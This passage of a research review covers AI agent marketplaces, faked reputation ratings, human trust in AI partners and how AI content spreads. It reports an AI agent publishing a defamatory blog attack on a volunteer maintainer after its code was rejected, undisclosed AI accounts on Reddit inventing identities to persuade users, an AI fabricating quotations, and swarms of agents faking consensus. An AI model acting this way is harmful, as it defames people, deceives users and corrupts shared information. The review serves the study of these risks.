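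These invented reviews appeared in the seller's own advertising, where a buyer has good reason to doubt them. A false score displayed by the marketplace would be harder to detect. In the rerun of Music Lab, agents running on many models relied heavily on earlier recommendation counts, so forged counts would probably influence them too.

Agents also favoured whichever offer arrived first. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a fast reply usually gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

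Taking the first offer hurts a customer only if some offers are better than others. Agents also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses made a poor early offer more likely. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer can use ratings only to decide whom to contact, so a quick, mediocre seller may beat a slower one that honestly earned five stars. Better ratings alone wouldn't fix this, though newer models may wait for more offers.

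### Making fakes more expensive

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) points out that many reputation systems depend on secret formulas, low stakes or outside information about users. A public registry can't keep its formula secret, and the stakes rise as agents spend more money. Most proposals therefore try to make ratings harder to fake.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task. ERC-8004 already has a field for proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that included such a proof, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Checking the proof may be difficult. On Base, 668 of 669 payment references led to one shared account that holds customers' money until the work is done, so the payment alone did not show which agent had earned it.

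Even a real payment is weak evidence that a rating is honest if a seller can buy from itself, since it loses only the fees. If a marketplace took 5%, a hundred fake $1 purchases would cost $5, which is still far more than the 27 cents that a hundred ratings cost on Base. But under the rule, newcomers would have to find a paying customer before they had any ratings, and free services could earn ratings only through verified tasks. On a public blockchain, competitors could also see who buys what from whom.

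Changing how ratings are counted is a cheaper way to limit manipulation. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, which a cap on ratings per reviewer would prevent. Using the median instead of the average would also help, because to move it much an attacker needs about as many ratings as everyone else combined. But agents have so few ratings that an attacker wouldn't need many. Five fake ratings, enough to outnumber four honest ones, would cost 1.4 cents.

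Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose limiting the combined influence of accounts with a common funder, and giving more weight to reviewers with evidence of a real interaction. The registry would then have to trace how each account was funded, and honest customers who funded their accounts through the same exchange might have to share a single vote. Reviewers without evidence of an interaction would have little influence.

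Another of their proposals is a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. Someone would have to judge the disputes, and honest critics without much money might stay silent rather than risk the deposit. Friedman and Resnick discuss a fee for each new name instead. A group can then trust newcomers immediately, because a cheat has to pay again for every new name. Charging the fee requires no personal information, but it has to exceed what one act of cheating can earn. Where single purchases are large, a fee that high would exclude honest newcomers who expect to earn little.

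In the design Friedman and Resnick prefer, a certificate provider gives each person one identifier per community, and encryption hides the link to the person's real name. Nobody can start again under a new identifier, so newcomers need not pay dues. But the provider has to make sure that nobody gets a second certificate, and an early mistake stays on a person's record permanently. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, since an agent is so easy to copy.

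### Limiting what a false rating can cost

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. Its payment protocol, also called AgentValve, is designed for markets where some sellers are dishonest, and it limits how much honest buyers can have at risk with those sellers at any moment.

AgentValve applies the max-flow idea to money. Suppose the café's agent trusts Ann's agent for up to $10, and Ann's trusts Birch for up to $10. The café can then pay Birch up to $10. When it pays, the protocol sets aside that much trust on both links until the café gives feedback. If the café is satisfied, the trust becomes available again and the café gains a direct link to Birch worth the amount it paid. A neutral report only frees the trust. A complaint permanently removes the trust from both links.

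Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit with two honest agents, A and C, and a dishonest agent, B, that controls four fakes. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest agents to B's group. B can create links worth 1,000 among its fakes, but every payment from A or C has to cross one of the first two links, so they can't have more than 20 at risk at once. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, the amount at risk stayed at its limit. When buyers instead relied on total positive feedback or total reported sales, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

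New sellers have to pay a non-refundable fee to enter, and in return they receive an equal amount of trust from accounts that the protocol assumes are honest. A $20 fee would let a seller take up to $20 in unresolved payments at a time, and satisfied customers would then raise the limit. A fraudster whose first buyers complain could take no more than the fee it had paid.

A market with few established relationships would also block many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from real Ethereum payments. In that network, 44% of sampled payments had no possible route, and even the loosest limits tested on the length and number of routes blocked another 6%. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, nearly all payments went through under those limits. A simple payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is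 a lot in a market where many agents earn less than a dollar.

The protocol also offers little privacy, because anyone can reconstruct the whole trust network from the blockchain. A competitor could see which suppliers a business trusts and for how much.

The limit applies to what buyers have at risk at one moment, so their losses over time can be larger. If a buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the protocol treats the silence as neutral and makes the trust available again. A seller whose faults take months to appear, such as an agent that writes insecure code, could cheat the same customers repeatedly. Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this damage that depends on the longest route allowed. With routes of up to six links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest sellers can destroy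 at most $5 of that trust.

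## How do people and AI agents come to trust each other?

People tend to treat a partner worse when it is labeled as an AI, even if it behaves exactly like a human partner. They can learn to prefer AI partners that treat them well, but experience doesn't always end this worse treatment. Where ratings are as unreliable as those on ERC-8004, a person may have only a label and a little direct experience to judge a partner by.

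### First impressions

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people aged 18 to 29 each played three repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds. They believed that one opponent was a person, one a rule-based program and one a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed person and about 48% with each supposed AI. The gap came mainly from the men, while women cooperated most with the supposed rule-based program. With 15 people of each sex, both patterns could easily be chance.

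*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment. Its 3,552 participants played two-player games, and there was less fairness, trust and cooperation when a language model was involved. But being labelled as an AI can also help an agent. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that people in a repeated trust game were more tolerant of uncooperative behaviour when it came from an AI.

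*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the penalty. It analysed 2,234 people who played in groups of three, dividing 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" but did not know their own label. Every player was a person, so any difference in results between those labelled "AI" and those labelled "Human" had to come from how the others responded to the label.

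In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled as human. They were included in the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but about 71% of the earnings gap came from receiving smaller amounts when they were included. The bias was already present in the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

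The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds, although the partners stayed the same. It was about as large when participants believed the AI was acting on a person's behalf (£0.15 per round) as when they believed it was autonomous (£0.16), though the data don't rule out a small difference. So a café owner who sends an agent to bargain over paper cups might get a worse deal than one who bargains in person, unless the agent is a better negotiator.

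### Less trust, or less generosity?

People can cooperate less with an AI without trusting it less. Someone who fully expects an AI to cooperate may still take advantage of it because they don't care whether it earns anything.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. In the nine studies that measured generosity, people were less generous and helpful to the artificial partners by 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person dealing with a human was more generous than about 74% of those dealing with a machine. But in the 18 studies where people had to take a risk that depended on the partner, the difference was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations). The literature search took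 place in February 2024, so the analysis covers none of today's agents.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. People expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The low opening offers in the bargaining game may have the same cause, although players may also have expected an AI to accept less.

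### Choosing between people and bots

People who can choose their partners have a selfish reason to find out which ones are reliable. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, which reports three studies with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points asked two candidates a question and read their replies. The selector then either kept the points or gave them to one candidate. If given away, the points tripled to 30, and the candidate chose how many to return. In mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, which knew the rules but received no advice on strategy.

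Players were anonymous and the pairings changed every round, so a selector could learn how bots or people generally behaved but couldn't build a record of any one candidate.

In the first study, bots were a much better choice than people, returning an average of 19.1 points compared with 11.4. Their replies were more than twice as long, so a selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. But the study did not label bots and people, and selectors chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%. They expected similar returns from both, 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from bots.

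Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues explain this with a model of learning in which each result moves an expectation part of the way towards what happened:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (points returned − old expectation)

Suppose a selector with a learning rate of 0.2 expects 12 points from everyone, and a bot returns 19. If the selector knows it was a bot, the expectation for bots rises to 13.4 and the expectation for people stays at 12. If the selector mistakes the bot for a person, the expectation for people rises instead. In the study, selectors attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and people's stinginess to bots. This confusion probably isn't the whole explanation, because selectors who pooled everything they saw would have expected about 15 points from each kind of candidate. They may also have started with low expectations and learned slowly.

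In the second study, some groups saw labels. During the first two rounds, selectors in these groups chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, although they expected no less from the bots. This again looks more like a lack of generosity than of trust. The chosen candidate could keep part of the 30 points, and some selectors may have wanted those points to go to a person. In the last five rounds, the preference reversed, with selectors choosing bots 54% of the time and people 39%.

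The third study lasted 18 rounds, and labels again hurt the bots at first and helped them later. Without labels, selectors also came to choose bots more often than people, by 50% to 41% in the second half, so they could learn something from the replies alone. But they became more likely to keep their points rather than trust anyone, especially if their expectations had been far off.

Human candidates did little to compete with the bots. In the labelled groups of the second study, they even returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often. They had little to gain from generosity because selectors would not recognise them later. People would have more reason to match the bots on a marketplace with individual ratings.

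### When people see only the group's total

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people played a game in groups of three people and one simple program. Each player received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by half before all four shared it equally. Some groups believed the fourth player was a person, and others believed it was an AI. After each of the ten rounds, participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings.

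The label made almost no difference to contributions. The averages in the two conditions were 0.4 tokens apart, and a statistical test ruled out a gap of more than 5. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, regardless of the fourth player's label.

This is weaker evidence of equal trust than it may seem. The program contributed everything in some groups, nothing in others, and the previous round's average in the rest, and this also made little difference to how participants behaved. People who hardly react to whether one member gives 100 tokens or none are unlikely to react much to that member's label. The test also treats participants as independent, although those in the same group influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

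### Does it depend on what people can see?

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label had no effect because nobody could tell what the AI had done. Together with the results on partner choice, this suggests that people rely on the label when they have nothing else, on a partner's conduct when they can see it, and on the group's behaviour when they see only the total, though the evidence supports only part of this rule.

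| Experiment | What people saw | How "AI" partners behaved | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Trust Collides* | One partner's choices over 50 rounds | Same model behind every label | Cooperation 6 points lower |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Two partners' offers over 10 rounds | People behind every label | Earnings 18% lower, with no clear change |
| Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues | Replies and returns from changing partners | Much more generous than people | Chosen less at first, more later |
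| Mutzner and colleagues | Group total only | Same programs behind both labels | No detectable effect |

In the first two experiments, the penalty remained even though people saw their partners' conduct round after round. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in prisoner's dilemmas of at least 50 rounds. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot, and even long experience of a cooperative bot did not overcome the bias.

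A better explanation also considers what people gain by treating an AI well. In the partner-choice game, a typical bot returned nearly 8 points more than a typical person, so players gave up points by avoiding bots. In the bargaining game, a player who offered an AI less could keep more, as long as someone accepted. In a prisoner's dilemma, a partner that reliably cooperates is also easy to exploit. Experience can correct people's mistaken expectations about AI partners, but it gives people who care less about what an AI earns no reason to treat it differently.

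Conversation may also build trust. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with another person. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating earns at least as many points on average as defecting if that chance is at least (37 − 30) ÷ (37 − 17), or 35%.

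People who couldn't talk to the AI cooperated in only 49% of rounds, even though the game was easily long enough to support cooperation. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. Among people who chatted before every round, those with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those with the AI.

The experiment found no sign of a penalty, but it can't show that conversation removed one, because nobody played a human partner without chat. The AI was also an unusually cooperative partner. It began at least nine out of ten games by cooperating and rarely defected first.

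None of these experiments varied only what people could see of a partner's conduct. A researcher could test its effect by repeating the common-pool game and showing half of the groups what each member contributed. Results may also differ between countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied 3,500 people in ten countries and found that features that raised trust in a chatbot in one country could lower it in another.

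### What models expect of people

An agent may also have to decide how much to risk on a person, for example when it pays a seller in advance. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether a model's training affects such decisions. They used a language model to write sets of about 12,000 documents, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The sets described people using AI assistants for the same tasks but with different motives. For example, a researcher might ask for a literature review to make findings accessible to others in one set, and to mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence in another.

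Kumar and colleagues then trained separate copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on the different sets and had them play a trust game. Each copy had $10 and could send any whole-dollar amount to another player, who received three times as much and could return some of it. The table shows the average amount two of the copies sent after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges.

| Other player and record | Copy trained on helpful users | Copy trained on exploitative users |
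|---|---|---|
| Person, good record | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Regular user of an AI assistant, good record | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, good record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, bad record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, bad record | $5.40 | $7.20 |

After identical good records, the copy trained on exploitative users sent an AI user about half as much as it sent a person in general. Yet both copies expected about $15 back if they sent an AI user the full $10. The people who expected no less from bots but chose humans showed the same gap between expectation and choice.

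The amounts show that the second copy's distrust was directed at people and did not make it more cautious about every risk. They were not carefully calculated, since a model that sends $7.20 to a device with a bad record is likely to lose most of it. Another open model, OLMo 3.1, also sent less to strangers after training on exploitative users ($1.10, compared with $3.40), but its responses to devices followed a different pattern.

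Groups also did worse with a distrustful copy in them. When Kumar and colleagues had one of these copies share a limited resource with four ordinary agents, all 15 groups exhausted it within a simulated year. With a copy trained on helpful users instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the year.

Ordinary training data would be less one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how strong such a bias is in the models people use. But beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. AI companies publish reports on how people use and misuse their products, and later models will probably learn from them. If this made a model more suspicious, honest users would face suspicion because of what other users had done.

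### The case for and against labels

People cooperate less at first with an honest agent that is labeled as AI. Without the label, though, the agent may never get full credit for its good conduct, because people can't tell its conduct from everyone else's.

The best argument for labels is that they help people learn. In the first partner-choice study, selectors made the most profitable choice in 68% of rounds when all the candidates were human, but in only 57% when the group included hidden bots, even though these mixed groups contained better partners. Selectors in the mixed groups also expected too much of people, which could hurt them in later dealings with strangers. Labels would matter even more if the bots were less reliable than the people, which the study didn't test. People may also feel deceived if they discover hidden agents later, as happened on Reddit. The EU's AI Act includes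 a duty to disclose.

The argument against labels is that their benefits take time and may never come. Someone who deals with an agent only once will never reach the later rounds, when selectors came to prefer bots, and in bargaining the penalty lasted all ten rounds. Labels can also hurt people who rely on an agent because they negotiate badly or don't speak the language, since they would get worse terms for using one.

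A vague warning that some members may be AI seems an imperfect compromise. According to *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, people behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was making the decisions. But selectors in the unlabelled groups of the second and third partner-choice studies had received such a warning and still learned less about bots than those who saw labels.

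Voluntary labels also let dishonest agents avoid the penalty by posing as people, which leaves honest agents to bear it. A platform could prevent this only if it could tell agents from people, which Moltbook could not. A label of just "AI" also gives every agent the same reputation, so one operator's dishonest agents can make people distrust other operators' agents.

Attaching a record to each agent or its operator would let people judge a particular agent instead of AI in general. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues deliberately left out such records, so their study can't show whether a good record would overcome the initial bias. In the bargaining game, ten rounds of direct experience with the same partners did not overcome it.

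## How does content from AI agents spread among people, and whom can it harm?

AI-written content spreads among people through the same votes, rankings and shares as anything else online. Researchers have measured several of these steps, but nobody has traced one agent's post through all of them. The clearest victims so far are forum users deceived by undisclosed AI accounts and a volunteer programmer whom an AI agent attacked by name.

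A full cascade would have five steps:

1. An operator's agents write many posts at almost no cost.
2. Some of the posts get early votes or replies, perhaps from the same operator's other agents.
3. The platform ranks those posts higher, so more people see them.
4. People share them on other sites.
5. Search engines, chatbots and other agents pick up the shared versions and repeat them.

Suppose each post or share leads to an average of R more. If R is less than 1, then N original posts lead to this many posts and shares in all:

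total = N ÷ (1 − R)

If each post prompts an average of R further posts, 100 original posts grow to a total of 125 at R = 0.2 and 1,000 at R = 0.9. Above R = 1, the spread can continue until it runs out of readers. Making posts easier to write increases N, the number of original posts, while votes, ranking and persuasive writing increase R.

The best evidence on the second and third steps comes from human content. In the 2013 upvote experiment and in Music Lab, early popularity led to more popularity, and the effect in Music Lab was stronger when the songs were ranked. There is hardly any evidence on how often people share what agents write. Screenshots from Moltbook spread widely, but some were fake or came from human marketers.

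### Hidden AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a section of Reddit with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author whose view has changed can award the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted comments there from dozens of accounts without disclosing that AI had written them. According to Willison, the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the AI was not acting autonomously.

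The accounts posted 1,783 comments, The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* (2025). In some comments, they claimed to be rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, or Black people who opposed Black Lives Matter.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* (2025) reports that accounts posting AI-written comments collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma. According to the researchers' draft, the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and users never raised the possibility that AI had written them. Comments tailored to the original poster's likely age, gender and politics did only slightly better than those written without any information about the poster.

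The comparison with humans is less clear than it looks. The draft accounted for how fast AI can reply, but a person willing to invent a fitting life story for every discussion might also have earned more deltas than usual. A delta records a change of view that someone stated in a public debate, and that change may not last. Outsiders can't settle either point, because the university has said the results will not be published.

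The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, in what the team called a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). The moderators accused the team of "psychological manipulation" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). At first the university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit then made legal demands, and the university told 404 Media that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, 2025).

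The case is good evidence on the second of the five steps. AI comments can earn real votes and a respectable record from people who think they are talking to other people. The case doesn't show whether the arguments then spread further.

### A one-dollar award from a bot

Simpler signals seem to have much less effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 fairly inexperienced Reddit users in twelve communities about advice and general knowledge. They randomly assigned the users to nine groups and gave those in eight groups a symbolic award worth $1, which appeared as a badge under the user's post or comment, along with a short private message.

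The message opened with either "Hi, Reddit stranger", from an apparently human account, or "I'm a bot, beep boop". It praised the user's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The ninth group received no message. Software ran both accounts, so the experiment tested the effect of the label rather than any difference between human and automated behaviour.

None of the awards made people post more over the next twelve hours. Recipients wrote back to the supposed human more often than to the bot. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to backfire, since their recipients then posted less and wrote less positively than users who got no award. When the supposed human praised someone's morals, that person's later posts received more votes.

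Both effects were small. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen winner of the bot's lottery would have kept up their posting better than a randomly chosen user without an award about 45% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For the extra votes after moral praise, the corresponding figure was about 54%.

Even these results may be due to chance. The study compared each of eight kinds of award with no award on nine outcomes, and four of the 72 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce between three and four on average. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results, and they acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears under stricter tests.

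The benefits seemed clearer in a separate analysis of people who had replied to the award. But people who answer a message are online and in the mood to write, whereas the comparison group included everybody.

The experiment found no cascade, since other users who read the recipients' later posts hardly responded differently. An earlier, larger Reddit experiment did find that awards encouraged people to post, but those awards were anonymous and came before Reddit changed its award system. Oda and colleagues expect manipulators to respond by simulating deeper conversation, which is roughly what the Zurich accounts did.

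### When people and AI learn from each other

Content can also change as it passes back and forth between people and AI. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) studied this with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The statements filled a five-by-five grid, with slightly more for the claim than against it. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the previous statements from that position and its neighbours, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it to fit the group's views.

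One grid used only people, 200 in all. Another was half people and half agents running Grok 4 Fast, and 21 more used only Grok agents. The people didn't know which statements came from AI.

To measure polarisation, Gaubert and colleagues scored each statement as 1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against) and took the variance across the grid. The variance started close to 1 and fell to 0.45 among people, an average of 0.36 among Grok agents and 0.20 in the mixed grid. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed grid.

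The evidence that AI helps people find common ground is weak, because the human and mixed grids each ran only once and the results of the Grok grids varied a lot. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.3, so two grids of the same kind could easily have differed by as much as the human and mixed grids did (0.45 versus 0.20). The instructions also affected polarisation, which rose from an average of 0.36 to 0.57 when Grok agents gave their own opinion instead of the group's. Lower polarisation isn't always an improvement, either. In the mixed grid, it fell partly because statements against the claim died out, which would be bad if those statements were right.

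There is better evidence that people can absorb an AI's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had people judge whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but the first group of participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "sad" 65% of the time.

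New participants then did the same task and saw the algorithm's answer after giving an initial answer of their own. These initial answers shifted from about 50% sad to about 56%. The loop had doubled the error from three percentage points to six. People who saw other people's answers did not pick up the bias in this way. An accurate algorithm made participants more accurate.

The faces were hard to read, so people had little besides the algorithm's answers to guide them, and the effect may be weaker for opinions they have held for years. The algorithm also gave no arguments for its answers, whereas an agent on a forum could. If a later model were trained on the second group's answers, it would start with twice the original bias, but the experiment did not include that step.

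### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers review proposed changes to it. On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed replacing one function with faster alternatives. Benchmarks suggested a speed gain of about 36%, as NDTV reported in *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* (2026). The agent's first attempt swapped all 52 uses of the function mechanically and failed the project's automatic tests, according to its own blog post, *First Open Source Contribution* (2026).

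Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, that Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the change be involved. The task was also meant for beginners. Shambaugh had spent more time describing it than it would have taken to code, so that a new contributor could learn from it.

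The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the code. In the post, the agent said Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It used his own contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, drew on personal information from elsewhere online, and presented invented details as fact.

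The dispute went viral, and the maintainers locked the discussion. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. Readers who had seen his account or the full discussion were less likely to side with it. This was an impression, not a systematic count, but it fits the theory of reputation. A reader who knows only that Shambaugh refused to help will judge him by that act alone, as in image scoring, while one who also knows why he refused can apply a second-order rule. The agent's post was gossip from a party with a stake in the result, a case that the proof for honest gossip does not cover.

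The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. His blog blocked AI tools, and he guessed that one of them had made up the quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. This is a small real example of the fifth step, in which software passes on a false version of a story that software started.

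The agent apologised in the discussion and in another post, but the attack stayed online. The agent kept proposing code to other projects. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a "social experiment". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive.

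### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh found from the public record on GitHub that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that stretch. A person could not easily have done this by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account. But an operator can send an agent a private instruction at any time without leaving a trace on GitHub. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but he pointed out that a person could easily have asked for it.

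The rest of the story depends largely on the operator's word. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described setting up the agent to find and fix bugs and blog about its work, then mostly sending it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional".

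The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. A post on the agent's blog contained nearly the same text, but the operator could post there too, so the post isn't independent confirmation.

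Shambaugh gave his own odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Fast research and writing, typical AI style, a combative personality file | Relies partly on an anonymous operator |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward | The apology and lack of further attacks don't suit a troll |
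| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No known attack of this kind before | 59 hours of regular activity |

These are the judgments of one careful person, who was also the target. To support the third explanation, he also cites an estimate that people posing as agents produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. The estimate apparently comes from Li's timing study, which classified agents as human-influenced, not as people posing as agents, and had serious flaws even as a test of human influence.

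This one case shows that an agent with ordinary tools can research a named person and publish an attack on them. If the personality file is genuine, it also shows that this can happen without an elaborate trick to disable the model's safeguards. But it doesn't show how often agents do such things, because OpenClaw was by then on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and agents that accept a rejection politely go unreported. The cause of the attack is also unknown, since the operator switched between several models and the agent had spent time on Moltbook. A researcher could find out more by giving many copies of an agent the same rejection, varying the model and the personality file, and counting the attacks.

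Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed personal data from the internet, and had time to write a reply the same day. Targets usually can't start again under a new name, as an agent can. The people most at risk are probably those with a traceable name but no audience of their own, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer asks a chatbot for a background check.

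### Could coordinated agents fake a consensus?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that would be harder to recognise than a single hostile post. The agents would keep lasting identities, pursue one goal in different words, adjust to people's reactions and need little supervision. Such a group could make a fringe opinion look widespread. It could also fill the web with text meant for AI companies to collect, so that future models repeat it.

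People sensibly treat agreement among strangers as evidence, but this habit can mislead them when the strangers aren't independent. Suppose each of five people independently has a two-in-three chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are 2⁵ to 1, or about 97%. If one person controls all five accounts, their agreement is worth one opinion at most, so the chance is no more than 67%. Similarly, research on human networks reviewed in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) shows that connected groups reliably reach a consensus, but that the consensus tends to be true only if influence is spread widely enough.

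Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) object, in *Misinformation reloaded?*, that more false content will hardly matter, because it is already plentiful and most people see little of it. On this view, AI increases N in the cascade formula but leaves R as low as before. This is a good argument against fears about volume, but it is weaker against fears about agents that hold conversations and upvote one another, because those tactics are meant to raise R.

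A second objection is that a large operation is hard to hide. The coordinated reviewers on ERC-8004 shared funding sources, and four busy accounts on Moltbook commented within seconds of one another. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) described a network of 1,140 AI-assisted Twitter accounts, which the researchers found because some of the accounts had accidentally posted a chatbot's refusal messages. A more careful operator would have avoided that mistake, and varying the wording and timing of posts would remove other clues.

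Known influence campaigns that used AI have had little success. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described five operations that used its models, and none had spread beyond its own accounts into real communities. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial service closer to what Schroeder and colleagues fear. Its operators used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

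These reports are only partly reassuring, because they describe older models and include only operations that the companies caught. The second operation also sought long-term contact with real users rather than viral reach, and the effect of such contact is much harder to measure than shares. The Zurich accounts went unrecognised for four months on a closely moderated forum, until their owners revealed them. So there is strong evidence that hidden AI accounts can pass as ordinary members, but almost none that they can shift what a large public believes.

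The reaction to the Zurich study makes it unlikely that anyone will test the second claim openly on a real platform. Researchers could instead use a private forum whose members know that some accounts may be fake. They could add the same number of agents to every group, let the agents coordinate in only half of the groups, and ask members afterwards what they believed and what they thought everyone else believed.

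## What does this mean for overseeing many agents at once?

An overseer who checks agents one at a time will miss failures that arise only when agents work together or watch one another. Testing whole groups can reveal many of these failures and is fairly cheap. Changes to platforms, rules on identity and disclosure, and agents that check other agents may also help, but there is less evidence for them.

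### What a test of one agent misses

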